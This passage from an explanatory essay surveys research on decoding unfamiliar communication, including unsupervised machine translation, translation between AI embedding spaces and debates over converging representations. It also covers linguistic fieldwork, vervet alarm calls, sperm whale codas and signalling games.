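over W and P together. Each is easy to find from the other. The pairing gives the rotation through the formula, and the rotation gives the pairing, because each word's translation is then the nearest foreign word. But the decoder starts with neither, and even ten words have 3.6 million possible pairings. Some methods avoid the rotation by comparing distances inside one space with distances inside the other, as with the triangles. *A Survey of Embedding Space Alignment Methods for Language and Knowledge Graphs* (2020) describes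 one that uses a measure called the Gromov–Wasserstein distance.

### Translation without a dictionary

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that a simple linear map could carry word embeddings from one language to another, but they needed 5,000 translated words to fit it. Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, did without the translated words. Their method goes roughly like this:

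1. Train a small network, the discriminator, to tell rotated English words from real Italian ones.
2. Adjust the rotation to fool the discriminator, and keep training both. If this works, the two clouds come to overlap.
3. Find common words that are each other's nearest neighbours, and treat them as a provisional dictionary.
4. Use the formula above to calculate the best rotation for that dictionary.

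They then translated each word as its nearest neighbour, with a correction for words that lie close to almost everything. The test used 1,500 words for each pair of languages, with 200,000 foreign words to choose from:

| English into | Correct without a dictionary | Correct with 5,000 translated words |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.7% | 81.4% |
| French | 82.3% | 81.1% |
| German | 74.0% | 73.5% |
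| Russian | 44.0% | 51.7% |
| Chinese | 32.5% | 42.7% |
| Esperanto | 28.2% | 29.3% |

A simpler method that matched only the general spread of the two clouds failed, so the finer details of their shape must matter. The researchers chose the best rotation without a dictionary by using the average similarity between words and their supposed translations, which closely tracked the real accuracy.

Two groups soon extended this to whole sentences. A central technique was back-translation, in which a crude system turns a real French sentence into poor English, and a second system learns to recover the original French from it. As the second system improves, it produces better training data for the first.

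Researchers usually score such systems with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely the short word sequences in a translation match those in a human translation. For English and French news, *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation* (2017) reports scores of 14 to 15. *Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only* (2017) reports 15.1 for news and 32.8 for image captions. *Phrase-Based & Neural Unsupervised Machine Translation* (2018) reports 28.1, and *Unsupervised Parallel Corpus Mining on Web Data* (2020) lists 37.5 for a 2019 system called MASS.

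These older systems remain better evidence than current language models of what can be done with structure alone. Current models translate much better, but the text they train on includes bilingual documents and dictionaries.

### Distant languages and different subjects

Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, tried Conneau's method on languages that the original study had left out. They compared it with a method that starts from words spelled identically in both languages, such as names:

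| Languages | Correct without any starting words | Correct starting from identical spellings |
|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 81.9% | 82.6% |
| English to Hungarian | 45.1% | 46.6% |
| English to Turkish | 32.7% | 39.2% |
| English to Greek | 0.1% | 43.0% |
| English to Finnish | 0.1% | 28.0% |
| English to Estonian | 0.0% | 31.5% |
| Estonian to Finnish | 29.6% | 24.4% |

The Finnish failure wasn't due to a shortage of text, because a corpus of 1.7 billion words gave the same result. Estonian and Finnish, which are closely related, matched each other reasonably well.

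A score of zero could mean that the clouds have such different shapes that no rotation fits, or that a good rotation exists but the search doesn't find it. Both seem to have played a part. Søgaard and colleagues took the ten most common English nouns and their German translations, linked each word to its nearest neighbour, and found that the two networks of links didn't match, so even closely related languages differ in detail. But when they repeated the Finnish, Estonian and Greek runs from other random starting points, about one run in ten did as well as Turkish. Those pairs had a usable solution that the search usually missed. *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2020) later improved the search and reported scores between 14% and 56% for Chinese, Japanese, Vietnamese and Thai, where earlier methods had often scored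 zero.

A difference in subject matter is harder to correct. Conneau's main results came from Wikipedia in both languages, which Søgaard and colleagues call a nearly parallel corpus because its editors cover many of the same topics in each language. When Conneau and colleagues switched to general web text, their accuracy for English to Italian fell from 66.2% to 45.1%, mostly because of the change of text. When Søgaard and colleagues paired parliamentary debates in one language with medical documents in another, accuracy fell close to zero. *Do We Really Need Fully Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Embeddings?* (2019) concludes that the shapes nearly match only for similar languages and similar subjects, and adds that similar languages usually have related words that could serve as a starting dictionary anyway.

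This is discouraging for anyone facing an unfamiliar mind, who can expect neither a similar language nor an encyclopedia on the same topics.

### Goldwasser's theory

Shafi Goldwasser, David Gruber, Adam Kalai and Orr Paradise asked what a decoder could do when the two sides talk about different things. They work with Project CETI, which studies sperm whales, and whales don't discuss smartphones. In Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, a correct translation is whatever a mermaid fluent in both languages would produce. (For a conversation about sonar, she might only manage "something about echolocation".)

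The decoder no longer looks for a translator whose output resembles ordinary English. The output only has to be plausible as a translation, according to a prior ρ, which gives every English text a probability. A language model could supply one, perhaps with a prompt that describes whales. Given m recorded messages x₁ to xₘ, the decoder chooses the translator f that minimises

log 1/ρ(f(x₁)) + log 1/ρ(f(x₂)) + … + log 1/ρ(f(xₘ))

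This is the total surprise of all the translations. The paper illustrates it with GPT-3, a language model from 2020. In one candidate translation, a speaker who is just back from the reef mentions the turtles at the reef. GPT-3 gives this text a probability of about 10⁻²². If the translator writes "ocean basin" in place of the first "reef" and makes another small mistake, the opening is just as plausible by itself, but the probability of the whole text drops to 10⁻²⁶. Writing "basin" both times makes the story consistent again, but its probability is still only about 10⁻²⁵, presumably because turtles don't live in ocean basins. To remain plausible, a wrong translator has to keep its errors consistent with each other and with everything the prior contains about the world.

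To find out how much text this takes, Goldwasser and colleagues analysed two simplified kinds of language. In the knowledge graph model, every sentence links two things, such as one animal that eats another. The paper gives three Welsh sentences:

- *bwytaodd siarc siarc*
- *bwytaodd eog bennog*
- *bwytaodd siarc eog*

The English speaker knows that sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, sharks eat sharks, and herring eat tiny crustaceans. *Bwytaodd* is in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". Only *siarc* occurs twice in one sentence, so it should be "shark". *Eog* is the other noun that appears with *siarc*, so it should be "salmon", and *bennog* must then be "herring". These matches are roughly correct, and they don't depend on the spelling of *siarc*.

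In the general case, the English graph has n things and the unknown language has r of them, with d links per thing on average. The agreement α runs from 0, where the two graphs are unrelated, to 1, where they agree on every link they could share. With 99% probability, the share of sentences that the chosen translator gets wrong is at most a constant times

log n / (α²d) + (1/α) × √(r log n / m)

Quadrupling the number of sentences halves the second term. The first term doesn't contain m, so some errors can remain however long the decoder listens. For instance, two groups of animals might have the same pattern of who eats whom, so the decoder couldn't tell them apart by structure alone. Only more links or better agreement can reduce the first term, and if the agreement halves, the decoder needs four times as many links per thing to compensate.

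This is why a more complex language can be easier to translate. Suppose both graphs have the same 10 animals. Identifying the right pairing among the 10! possibilities takes 21.8 bits, and there are 100 possible sentences of the form "this eats that" to compare. With 100 animals, it takes 525 bits, but there are 10,000 possible sentences, so each has to provide only 0.05 bits instead of 0.22. Shannon made the same comparison for ciphers, between the size of the key and the redundancy of the text. The benefit depends on the links being irregular, which the model ensures by drawing them at random. If everything ate everything, adding animals would not make the food web easier to match.

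The other model, called common nonsense, doesn't require sentences to have any parts. It assumes only that a random fraction α of texts are ones nobody would produce in either language, like "I died 3 times tomorrow". A wrong translator will sooner or later turn a real message into nonsense. If a tenth of all texts are nonsense and a translator sends 100 messages to random wrong texts, the chance that it avoids nonsense every time is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. But a decoder who considers billions of translators would expect some to survive by luck. The bound on the error is therefore a constant times

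ln(number of candidate translators) / (α × m)

as long as m is smaller than the number of texts in the language. The translator has to be simple compared with the language, or there will be too many candidates to rule out.

These results guarantee that the evidence is enough to identify a good translator, but not that anyone could find it in a reasonable time. They also assume that the correct translator is among the candidates and that the prior never treats a true translation as impossible. An English language model used as the prior might well rule out a true translation of what a whale communicates. The researchers also raise a stranger possibility, that two beings could converse through a wrong translator and both find the conversation perfectly natural.

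### Translating languages that agents invented

Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, tested the idea on languages that no human had designed. They trained pairs of neural networks to play a game. One network sees a photograph and sends six symbols, each chosen from a set of 64. The other uses the symbols to pick out the same photograph from ten. Trained pairs succeeded 71% to 80% of the time, depending on the version of the game, compared with 14% for untrained pairs.

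The researchers collected the messages and a separate pile of English image captions, without any record of which message went with which caption. They adapted a translation system of the kind described above to both piles and compared its English with five human captions of the photograph, counting the closest:

| How the nine wrong photographs were chosen | BLEU score |
|---|---|
| From other categories, one from each | 9.2 |
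| From the same category, such as other giraffes | 7.4 |
| At random | 6.9 |
| From the same broad group, such as other animals | 6.1 |
| (Messages from untrained networks) | 0.07 |

The same system scored 5.7 on Chinese captions, though it had fewer of them to learn from. The translations generally captured a photograph's main object or theme but not all the details, and they sometimes ended with something that wasn't in the photo, such as a mouse.

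So the messages contain something that can be recovered from their structure, but the test conditions favoured the method. The captions described photographs from the same collection used in the game, so the subject matter matched almost perfectly. Both networks also shared a visual system that had already learned to recognise human object categories. The near-zero score for untrained networks is a weak comparison, because real captions share many phrases and a fluent caption of the wrong photograph would probably score higher. The gap is smaller on a separate measure of how well the English fits the photograph, where untrained networks scored 0.15, trained ones 0.18 to 0.19 and human captions 0.29.

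The results also don't clearly support the theory that complexity helps. The game with wrong photographs from the same broad group produced the most varied messages and the worst translations. This doesn't contradict the theory, which concerns links between reusable parts, because varied messages don't necessarily have any. But variety alone isn't a good sign that an animal's calls can be translated.

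### The octopus on the telegraph cable

All of this research assumes that relations among symbols can reveal what the symbols mean. *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, argues that such relations cannot. In its thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands talk by telegraph. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is so good at finding patterns that it learns to predict each person's replies. One day it cuts the cable and replies in place of one of them.

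The octopus handles small talk well, and when the remaining islander describes a home-made coconut catapult, it can reply with suitable praise. Then the islander reports being chased by a bear, with only some sticks available, and asks what to do. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, so it can't work out an answer.

The story supports Bender and Koller's argument about meaning, which they define as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate, usually about something outside language. A learner who has only the expressions has only one side of this relation and cannot work out the other, however skilled the learner is.

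The bear example is the less convincing part of the argument, because people have written so much about bears that current language models give sensible advice about them. But the general argument doesn't depend on the example, and it seems right for a single system. A triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5 has a definite shape, but its corners don't stand for anything if there is no other triangle to match it with.

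The octopus, however, has a second system, its own knowledge of the sea. Anders Søgaard, who had documented many failures of word matching, replied along these lines in *Grounding the Vector Space of an Octopus* (2023). He argues that concepts occur together in stable patterns across languages and senses, because people talk about a fairly stable world. If so, a learner could discover what English words refer to by matching their pattern to the pattern of things it has perceived.

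Bender and Koller accept that a learner with expressions and other suitable data might learn meanings, so the disagreement is mostly about whether the octopus's experience is suitable. The octopus might learn "eat", "bigger than" and "rock", since it has experience of all three, but "coconut" would be much harder. It would also have to match language to perception, which differ from each other much more than English and French do.

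### Translating between AI models

The best recent demonstration of matching is limited to language. Different AI models embed the same text as different lists of numbers. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that learns to translate between such models without examples of the same text embedded by both.

Their program, vec2vec, converts the embeddings of both models into a shared space and back out again. As in Conneau's method, discriminators check that the results resemble real embeddings. An embedding must also return unchanged when it goes into the shared space and straight back, and when it makes a round trip through the other model's space. Finally, translation must preserve how similar any two texts are. Removing either the round-trip requirement or the similarity requirement reduced accuracy on one pair of models from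 91% to zero.

The researchers trained on a million texts from each side and then looked for each translated embedding's true counterpart among 8,192 candidates. For models built on different underlying networks, the nearest candidate was the right one between 82% and 100% of the time. Models built on the same underlying network were so alike that they matched almost perfectly without translation, so those pairs add little evidence. The results matter for privacy because someone who steals a database of embeddings could translate them and recover part of the text. For some pairs of models, an AI judge found that the reconstructions revealed information from up to 80% of a sample of company emails.

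The limits resemble those from 2018. Both sets of training texts came from a single collection of search questions and Wikipedia answers. On medical records, accuracy for models with different underlying networks dropped to between 1% and 60%. For CLIP, a model trained partly on images, it ranged from 0% to 72%. Training was also unstable, so the researchers ran it several times and kept the best result.

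### Do separately trained models converge?

Jha and colleagues took their idea from Minyoung Huh and three co-authors, who proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024. The hypothesis is that neural networks converge on the same representation of the world as they become more capable, whether they learn from text, images or other data. If this were true, it would give the octopus a good chance.

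Huh's group measured convergence by comparing neighbours. They took 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture, they listed the ten most similar pictures according to a vision model, and for its caption, the ten most similar captions according to a language model. The score is the average share of items that appear on both lists. Better language models got higher scores, but the scores were modest. One typical pair of models scored 0.135, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten, where chance would give 0.01.

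*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) points out that larger models can seem more alike by chance. They represent each item with a longer list of numbers, which raises some similarity scores even for unrelated data, and they have more layers, which gives a search for the best-matching layers more chances to succeed. The paper corrects for this by shuffling the captions and measuring how much similarity chance alone produces. After the correction, the correlation between a model's language ability and its fit to vision models fell from 0.89 to 0.39 when fit was measured by rotating one whole space onto the other, but stayed near 0.85 when it was measured by shared neighbours. The paper concludes that models come to agree on which things are close together, but not on the distances between them.

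In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) attributed even the shared neighbours to the small number of pictures. Among 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. Among millions, the vision model finds a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008.

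In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) attribute at least part of this drop to the test itself, because ten neighbours out of 15 million is a much stricter test than ten out of 1,024. If the number of neighbours grows with the collection, the score holds steady. Koepke and colleagues found this too, but they take it to mean that the models share broad categories and not fine detail. Their best evidence is that two vision models, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the strict test. Longer captions helped only up to 100 to 250 words, so the gap isn't just due to what the captions leave out.

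Shi and colleagues also showed that Gröger's correction can remove a trend when applied to the best match over many layers. At fixed layers, the trend in overall similarity kept its direction, so they regard convergence of the whole structure as an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that relations converge both locally and across the whole space but exact distances do not. However, its evidence for the whole space comes from trees that link all the items by their shortest connections, and Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links simply joined nearest neighbours.

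The present evidence therefore suggests that a decoder could match "car" with pictures of cars, but gives much less reason to expect it to match a particular make seen from a particular angle. Experiments on matching images to words without any pairs fit this pattern. Koepke and colleagues mention one that worked on collections with a hundred categories, but say such results don't carry over to realistic data. When pairs are available, the mapping between two spaces can be simpler. *DuoJEPA* (2026) reports that two separately trained spaces differed by little more than an approximate rotation, and that a more flexible linear map did at most marginally better.

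### Natural abstractions

The AI researcher John Wentworth has given a reason to expect some convergence, whatever current measurements show. According to his 2021 natural abstraction hypothesis, most of the detail in any part of the world makes no difference far away. For example, a litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but an engineer across the room needs only its temperature, pressure and a few other numbers. Wentworth expects a wide range of minds to learn the same summaries because they capture what is useful to know from a distance.

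In later work with David Lorell, he made this more precise. Suppose one observer sees 1,000 flips of a bent coin and another sees the next 1,000. The coin's bias, say 70% heads, meets two conditions:

- Each observer can estimate it well from their own flips.
- Anyone who knows it learns nothing more about one set of flips from seeing the other.

A quantity like this is a good candidate for a concept both observers will have, even though they share no data. The exact order of heads and tails in the first set fails the first condition, so we shouldn't expect a stranger to have a concept for it.

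This is a better argument than Minsky's claim that simple ideas are few, because it says which ideas should be shared and why. It works best for physical quantities and ordinary objects, but many human concepts also depend on purposes. A weed is a plant that a gardener doesn't want, and a mind that doesn't garden could know everything about plants without dividing them up that way.

### Shared world or shared data?

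Two systems may match because they describe the same world or because they learned from the same people. Nearly all the successes so far involve both. Wikipedia's editors choose similar topics in every language, and the embedding models learned largely from human writing on the internet. Photographs also reflect people's choices about what to photograph. Koepke and colleagues say that agreement on broad categories is to be expected from overlapping internet data.

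Networks can also match because they share a design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models before and after training and found them more alike before training, with a similarity of 0.86, than after, when it was 0.61. It attributes the remaining likeness to shared architecture and shared statistics in the data, not to a common model of reality. That conclusion is a little too strong, because the statistics partly reflect the world the data describe. A philosophical paper, *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), adds that similarity scores can't distinguish systems that represent the same thing from systems that merely correlate, unless someone also examines how each system uses the states being compared.

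The clearest case of convergence without shared human data comes from biology. *Convergence Without Understanding* notes that the early visual areas of very different mammals contain similar detectors for edges and their orientation, because natural scenes have the same statistics for all of them. The systems that use this information to plan and act vary much more between species.

Someone trying to interpret a language model has the advantage of shared data. The model learned from the decoder's own culture, so its broad categories are likely to have human counterparts. People who record whales have no shared data and would need some other source of common ground.

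## What do shared surroundings and interaction add?

Ten thousand more recordings of whale calls may fit the same rival interpretations as the first ten thousand. New recordings help only if they happen to capture a situation in which those interpretations lead to different predictions, whereas an experimenter can create such a situation on purpose.

Programmers rely on this when they work out an undocumented file format. Suppose an engineer collects a thousand saved files from players of a video game and finds two numbers that both rise as the game goes on. One is probably the player's coins and the other the score. If players hardly ever spend their coins, another thousand files may not show which is which. But an engineer who has the game can save it, spend one coin, save again and see which number went down. Other tests work in much the same way:

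| What the engineer does | What happens | What the engineer concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Names the character AAAA, then BBBB | Four bytes change from 65 to 66 | The name is here, with one byte per letter |
| Saves with 1,000 coins, then with 999 | The bytes 232 and 3 become 231 and 3 | The coins are here, as 232 + 3 × 256 |
| Saves twice, ten seconds apart | One number goes up by ten | That number is a clock counting seconds |
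| Changes the byte before the name from 4 to 200, then loads the file | The game reports an invalid length | That byte gives the length of the name |

Sometimes nearly every byte changes after one small edit. The file is then probably encrypted, and comparing saves won't get the engineer much further.

Even an ideal experimenter can't separate two readings that predict the same result for every possible experiment, so this method can't rule out Quine's shifted readings either. The experimenter also has to think of the right test. The engineer tries names and coins because they already know what games keep track of.

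### Fieldwork without a shared language

Linguists sometimes learn a language from speakers with whom they share no other language. The American linguist Kenneth Pike demonstrated this on stage with speakers he had never met, using props such as leaves and sticks.

Suppose the linguist drops a leaf and the speaker says *tulo mek*. When the linguist drops a stick, the speaker says *sipa mek*, and when the linguist picks it up, *sipa dor*. The linguist can guess that *tulo* is "leaf", *sipa* is "stick", *mek* is "drop" and *dor* is "pick up". But *mek* might mean "fall", so the linguist lets the stick roll off a table by itself. If the speaker says *sipa mek* again, "fall" is the better guess.

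The linguist Andrew McKenzie (2022), in *Investigating the foundations of meaning in a xenolanguage*, considered how much of this would carry over to an alien language:

| What fieldwork relies on | What McKenzie expects of an alien language |
|---|---|
| Words that refer to objects | Safe to assume |
| Acts such as stating and asking | Some equivalent, perhaps with kinds that humans lack |
| Words such as "I" and "you" | Likely, though aliens may divide up the roles differently |
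| A division between things and events | Possibly quite different |
| Sentences whose meaning comes from their parts | Uncertain, and fieldwork would be much harder without it |
| Cooperation between speaker and listener | An open question |

Pointing is ambiguous. If a linguist points at a sitting dog and says "dog", the alien might think the word describes the dog's fur, its mood or the act of sitting, much as Quine's linguist couldn't tell whether a word meant rabbits or their parts. The alien might also think the linguist is claiming the dog or offering it as a gift.

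McKenzie is fairly optimistic about this problem, because people have overcome it many times. Strangers with no common language have developed pidgins, which are simplified languages for dealing with one another. Jacques Cartier's account of his 1535–36 voyage lists words from villages along the St Lawrence River. The list is good enough for linguists to tell that the villagers spoke an Iroquoian language distinct from any still known.

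But these people shared much more than the riverbank. Fieldworkers often begin with a list of basic words that the linguist Morris Swadesh compiled from experiences common to all humans, but an alien may know nothing of fog, grass or hands. McKenzie took 25 words from the list and estimated that 20 might work with a human language, but only a handful with an alien one at first.

McKenzie doesn't think a linguist needs to see into the speaker's mind. An optometrist can't see what a patient sees either, but can prescribe the right glasses from the patient's answers. Similarly, if two speakers always agree about which objects are cats, we can reasonably conclude that they mean the same thing by "cat". Quine would say this shows only that the word has the same stimulus meaning for both speakers. That would still be enough for most of what people want from a translation.

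### If a lion could talk

Ludwig Wittgenstein doubted that observation and practice would be enough to understand a very different creature. "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him," he wrote in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He held that words get their meaning from a form of life, the activities, needs and natural reactions of the people who use them. On his view, we can interpret an unknown language because we share much of our behaviour with its speakers.

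Pointing is an example of such behaviour. Wittgenstein imagined someone who naturally responds to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip towards the wrist. If a linguist tried to correct this person by pointing at the right object, the person would make the same mistake again.

On a strong reading of the remark about the lion, nobody could translate its words at all. Against this, Davidson's later work suggests that if we couldn't interpret any of the lion's noises, we would have no good reason to think it was talking. A weaker reading seems closer to what Wittgenstein meant. Just before the remark, he describes people who visit a strange country, master its language and still can't understand the inhabitants. A translator might likewise get every one of the lion's sentences right and not see why the lion would say them.

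Fieldwork can't settle this, because every linguist and every speaker so far has been human. Pike's success with leaves and sticks is what Wittgenstein would have predicted. Fieldwork does show what people can learn from shared surroundings before they know much about each other's customs. Learners pick up the words for "leaf" and "fall" quickly, but to learn the word for "promise" they have to recognise when somebody is making one.

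In Scientific American's *How Might Aliens Communicate?*, the linguist Elin McCready questions the assumption that everybody in the universe would use language for the same things as humans. Even humans use it to joke, tell stories, perform rituals and lie, as well as to exchange facts. Davidson's principle of charity can therefore mislead an interpreter who mistakes a harvest chant for a report on the harvest. The interpreter will look for a translation that makes the chant true whenever people chant it, and will probably choose the wrong one.

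Animals offer a better test than other humans, because they share our planet but only part of our form of life.

### Playing calls back to monkeys

In a playback experiment, researchers play a recorded call to an animal and watch what it does. The classic example is *Monkey responses to three different alarm calls* (Seyfarth, Cheney and Marler, 1980), which studied vervet monkeys in Amboseli, Kenya. These monkeys give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes.

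The researchers spent 1,500 hours systematically sampling the monkeys' social behaviour and recorded as many calls as they could. They analysed only the calls for which an observer had identified the caller, what had prompted the call and how nearby monkeys seemed to respond. More than 100 of the recordings were alarm calls. But more recordings of real leopard encounters would not have shown why monkeys run when a neighbour calls. They may be responding to the call, to the sight of the leopard or to the caller running.

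The researchers played the calls from a loudspeaker when no predator was present. The monkeys still responded correctly, running into trees when they heard leopard alarms, looking up for eagle alarms, and looking down for snake alarms.

The team also found that adult monkeys called mainly at leopards, martial eagles and pythons. Infants were less selective. They used the leopard alarm for a range of mammals, the eagle alarm for many kinds of bird, and the snake alarm for things that only looked like snakes.

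Later work has complicated the idea that each call is a word for a predator. *Vervets revisited* (Price, Wadewitz and colleagues, 2015) confirmed that the calls for the three predators sound clearly different, but noted that vervets make similar sounds during aggression. *Context-dependent alarm responses in wild vervet monkeys* reports that males also bark in much the same way at ground predators and at neighbouring groups. *Meaning attribution in the West African green monkey* reports that females of a closely related species give similar chirps to snakes and leopards. A listener may therefore need to know what else is going on in order to respond correctly. Forty years after the original experiment, Fischer, one of Price's co-authors, concluded that primate communication has less in common with human speech than many scholars had hoped.

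### The structure of sperm whale codas

Sperm whales communicate in codas, bursts of clicks that usually last less than two seconds. One common Caribbean coda, which researchers write as 1+1+3, has two separate clicks followed by three close together. Researchers had sorted the codas of one Caribbean clan into 21 types by the number and timing of their clicks. Sharma, Gero and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual and combinatorial structure in sperm whale vocalisations*, re-examined 8,719 codas from at least 60 whales in that clan and described them with four features instead:

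| Feature | What varies | Number of options |
|---|---|---|
| Rhythm | The relative spacing of the clicks | 18 |
| Tempo | The length of the whole coda | 5 |
| Ornamentation | Whether there is an extra click at the end | 2 |
| Rubato | Whether successive codas get longer, get shorter or stay the same | 3 |

If whales used every combination equally often, a coda could carry log₂(18 × 5 × 2 × 3) ≈ 9.1 bits, about twice the 4.4 bits available from 21 types. The real figure must be lower. Sharma and colleagues found at least 143 combinations that whales use frequently, and Gero, Whitehead and Rendell (2016), in *Individual, unit and vocal clan level identity cues in sperm whale codas*, found that two of the older types made up 65% of the codas they studied. The number of bits measures capacity, so it doesn't show whether whales use codas to send messages.

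The clicks vary in sound as well as timing. Beguš, Sprouse and colleagues (2025), in *Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas*, analysed 1,214 codas and found two main kinds. Below 10 kilohertz, an a-coda has one strong frequency, at about 5.8 kilohertz, while an i-coda has two, at about 3.8 and 6.6 kilohertz. In human speech, differences between such frequencies distinguish vowels. The clicks in a coda are nearly always all of one kind, which suggests that the whale controls the difference.

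Beguš, Dąbkowski and colleagues (2026), in *The phonology of sperm whale coda vowels*, found that a-codas are generally longer than i-codas, and that i-codas come in a short and a long form. They also found that when a click at the edge of a coda differs in kind from the rest, it often matches the neighbouring coda, much as people blend adjacent speech sounds. Sinha and Chavan (2026), in *Rhythm of the Deep*, examined 1,952 codas and found that the two preceding codas predict the next one better than the preceding coda alone.

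Some earlier findings have held up better than others. Cordivari (2026), in *Calibrating exchange-level claims about sperm whale codas against surrogates*, reanalysed the data from Sharma and colleagues by comparing the real recordings with artificial ones. Cordivari made some of the artificial recordings by shuffling the gaps between each whale's codas, which preserved each whale's own habits but removed its responses to the others.

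Rubato passed every test of whether it is a real pattern. Sharma and colleagues had also argued that whales perceive it and imitate one another. Cordivari found that changes in tempo were correlated between whales, but the correlation was just as strong in artificial recordings with no link between the whales. The evidence that ornaments mark the edges of a sequence was weaker too. It appeared only when Cordivari treated a silence of 10 to 15 seconds as the end of a sequence, so the result depends on an earlier choice about how to divide the recording.

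The most surprising result is that whales took turns less often than expected by chance. Sharma and colleagues counted a turn when a whale started within two seconds of the end of another whale's coda. This happened in 13.6% of neighbouring pairs, compared with 23.4% in the shuffled recordings. Whales overlapped far more often than chance would predict, and otherwise tended to wait longer. This part of the analysis assumes that the whales were within about 750 metres of each other on average, because a constant one-second delay in the sound's arrival could remove the effect.

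### What sperm whales use codas for

None of these patterns shows what a coda means. The best-established use of codas is social. Different clans favour different codas, and researchers have good evidence that whales use them to signal their clan. Beguš and colleagues say nobody has yet shown that a coda refers to anything.

Two recent studies have connected codas with events. In 2023, researchers off Dominica recorded a sperm whale birth with all 11 members of the mother's social unit present. Aluma, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Description of a Collaborative Sperm Whale Birth*, found that the style of the codas changed at key moments, such as the start of the birth and a meeting with pilot whales soon afterwards. This is useful evidence about when whales change their calls, but it doesn't show what the calls mean, because people at a birth also change how they talk, whatever they are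 talking about.

The other study compared nearly 1,400 codas from 15 whales, recorded with and without ship noise. Near ships, the whales made shorter codas and more a-codas, according to National Geographic's *When ships are nearby, sperm whales change their calls* (2026). Gašper Beguš, a linguist on the study, told the magazine that this might be "the first glimpse of meaning in those vowels". His co-author David Gruber said it was still unclear whether the whales were talking about the boats or just reacting to the noise. The researchers had more trouble telling a-codas from i-codas in noise. If noise hides one of an i-coda's two frequencies, the coda could look like an a-coda, so some of the apparent increase in a-codas might come from the recording.

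To choose between these explanations, researchers could follow the vervet experiment by playing a-codas when no ship is near and seeing whether the whales behave as they do around ships. That behaviour would be evidence for meaning, but its absence might only show that the whales had noticed something odd about the loudspeaker.

Sharma and colleagues ran no playback experiments but said that research on meaning would need them. They advised caution because the population is extremely vulnerable and playback could affect it for a long time. Researchers must also understand the structure of codas well enough to create a test call that differs from another in only one respect. This is the circularity problem again, because playback is meant to reveal which differences matter to the whales.

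In Alaska in 2021, researchers trying interactive playback recorded a humpback whale call known as a "whup" and played it the next day to a female called Twain, who stayed within 100 metres of the boat. *Interactive bioacoustic playback as a tool for detecting and exploring nonhuman intelligence* describes 20-minute periods before, during and after the broadcast, with observers on deck who didn't know when the sound was playing. Twain called back, and the gaps between her calls at first roughly matched those in the broadcast, but she then became agitated and stopped taking part. So a whale will sometimes adjust its timing to a human broadcast, but we can't learn what a whup means from one whale and one call.

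Luke Rendell, who has studied sperm whales for almost three decades, thinks it is a mistake to compare their codas to language. He considers codas closer to chorusing than to conversation, and suggests that they help a group stay together as music does for people (Hulick, 2025, *Could AI Help Humanity Understand Whales?*). Cordivari's results on overlapping codas fit that view rather well. If Rendell is right, a translator that produces an English sentence for every coda will be wrong even if its output is fluent.

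### Signalling games

Before he wrote about Karl, David Lewis showed in *Convention* (1969) how sounds or lights with no meaning of their own could acquire one through use. He modelled this with a signalling game, in which a sender and a receiver both gain when the receiver acts correctly. In one of his examples, from the American Revolution, a man in a church tower can see whether British troops are coming by land or by sea and can hang up one lantern or two. Paul Revere sees only the lanterns and has to give the right warning.

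Suppose that land and sea are equally likely. Each man has four possible plans, and the table shows how often each pair of plans leads to the right warning:

| The man in the tower | Revere reads one as land, two as sea | Revere reads one as sea, two as land | Revere always warns of land | Revere always warns of sea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for land, two for sea | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Two for land, one for sea | 0% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
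| Always one | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always two | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Two combinations work perfectly, differing only in which lantern signal means which attack. Nothing in the game favours either, so a decoder who knew every number in the table still couldn't say what one lantern means. But somebody who sees one lantern, and then sees Revere correctly warn of an attack by land, can work out the convention in one night. With ten situations and ten signals there are 3,628,800 perfect conventions, but observing nine of the situations with their signals is enough to identify the one in use. Shared surroundings can therefore reveal meanings that listening to the signals alone never would. The observer must, however, divide the world into the same situations as the players, which is easy with land and sea but much harder with whales.

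The players don't have to agree on a convention beforehand. In 2009 Raffaele Argiento and three co-authors proved that in this smallest version of the game, two players who repeat whatever has worked will end up with a perfect convention, though which one depends on chance early successes.

Observation still leaves open whether a signal is a report or an instruction. One lantern might mean "they are coming by land" or "give the warning about land", and in this game the two always go together. Lewis thought we could distinguish them when the receiver has some choice about how to act. Similarly, the vervets' leopard call might mean "leopard" or "get into a tree". An eagle call may make a vervet look up or run into a bush, which fits "eagle" somewhat better than any single command.

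### Finding a protocol by trial and error

Lewis's players can tell whether they have succeeded. In *Universal Semantic Communication I* (2008), the computer scientists Brendan Juba and Madhu Sudan showed how much this helps. They imagined a user and a server that share no language. The user has a hard problem that the server could help solve. They assumed only that the server was helpful, meaning that some way of talking to it would get the problem solved. Its messages could be unlike any known language.

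The user can then proceed like this:

1. List every possible program for talking to the server, starting with the shortest.
2. Run each for a limited time and collect its answer.
3. Check the answer, and stop if it is correct.
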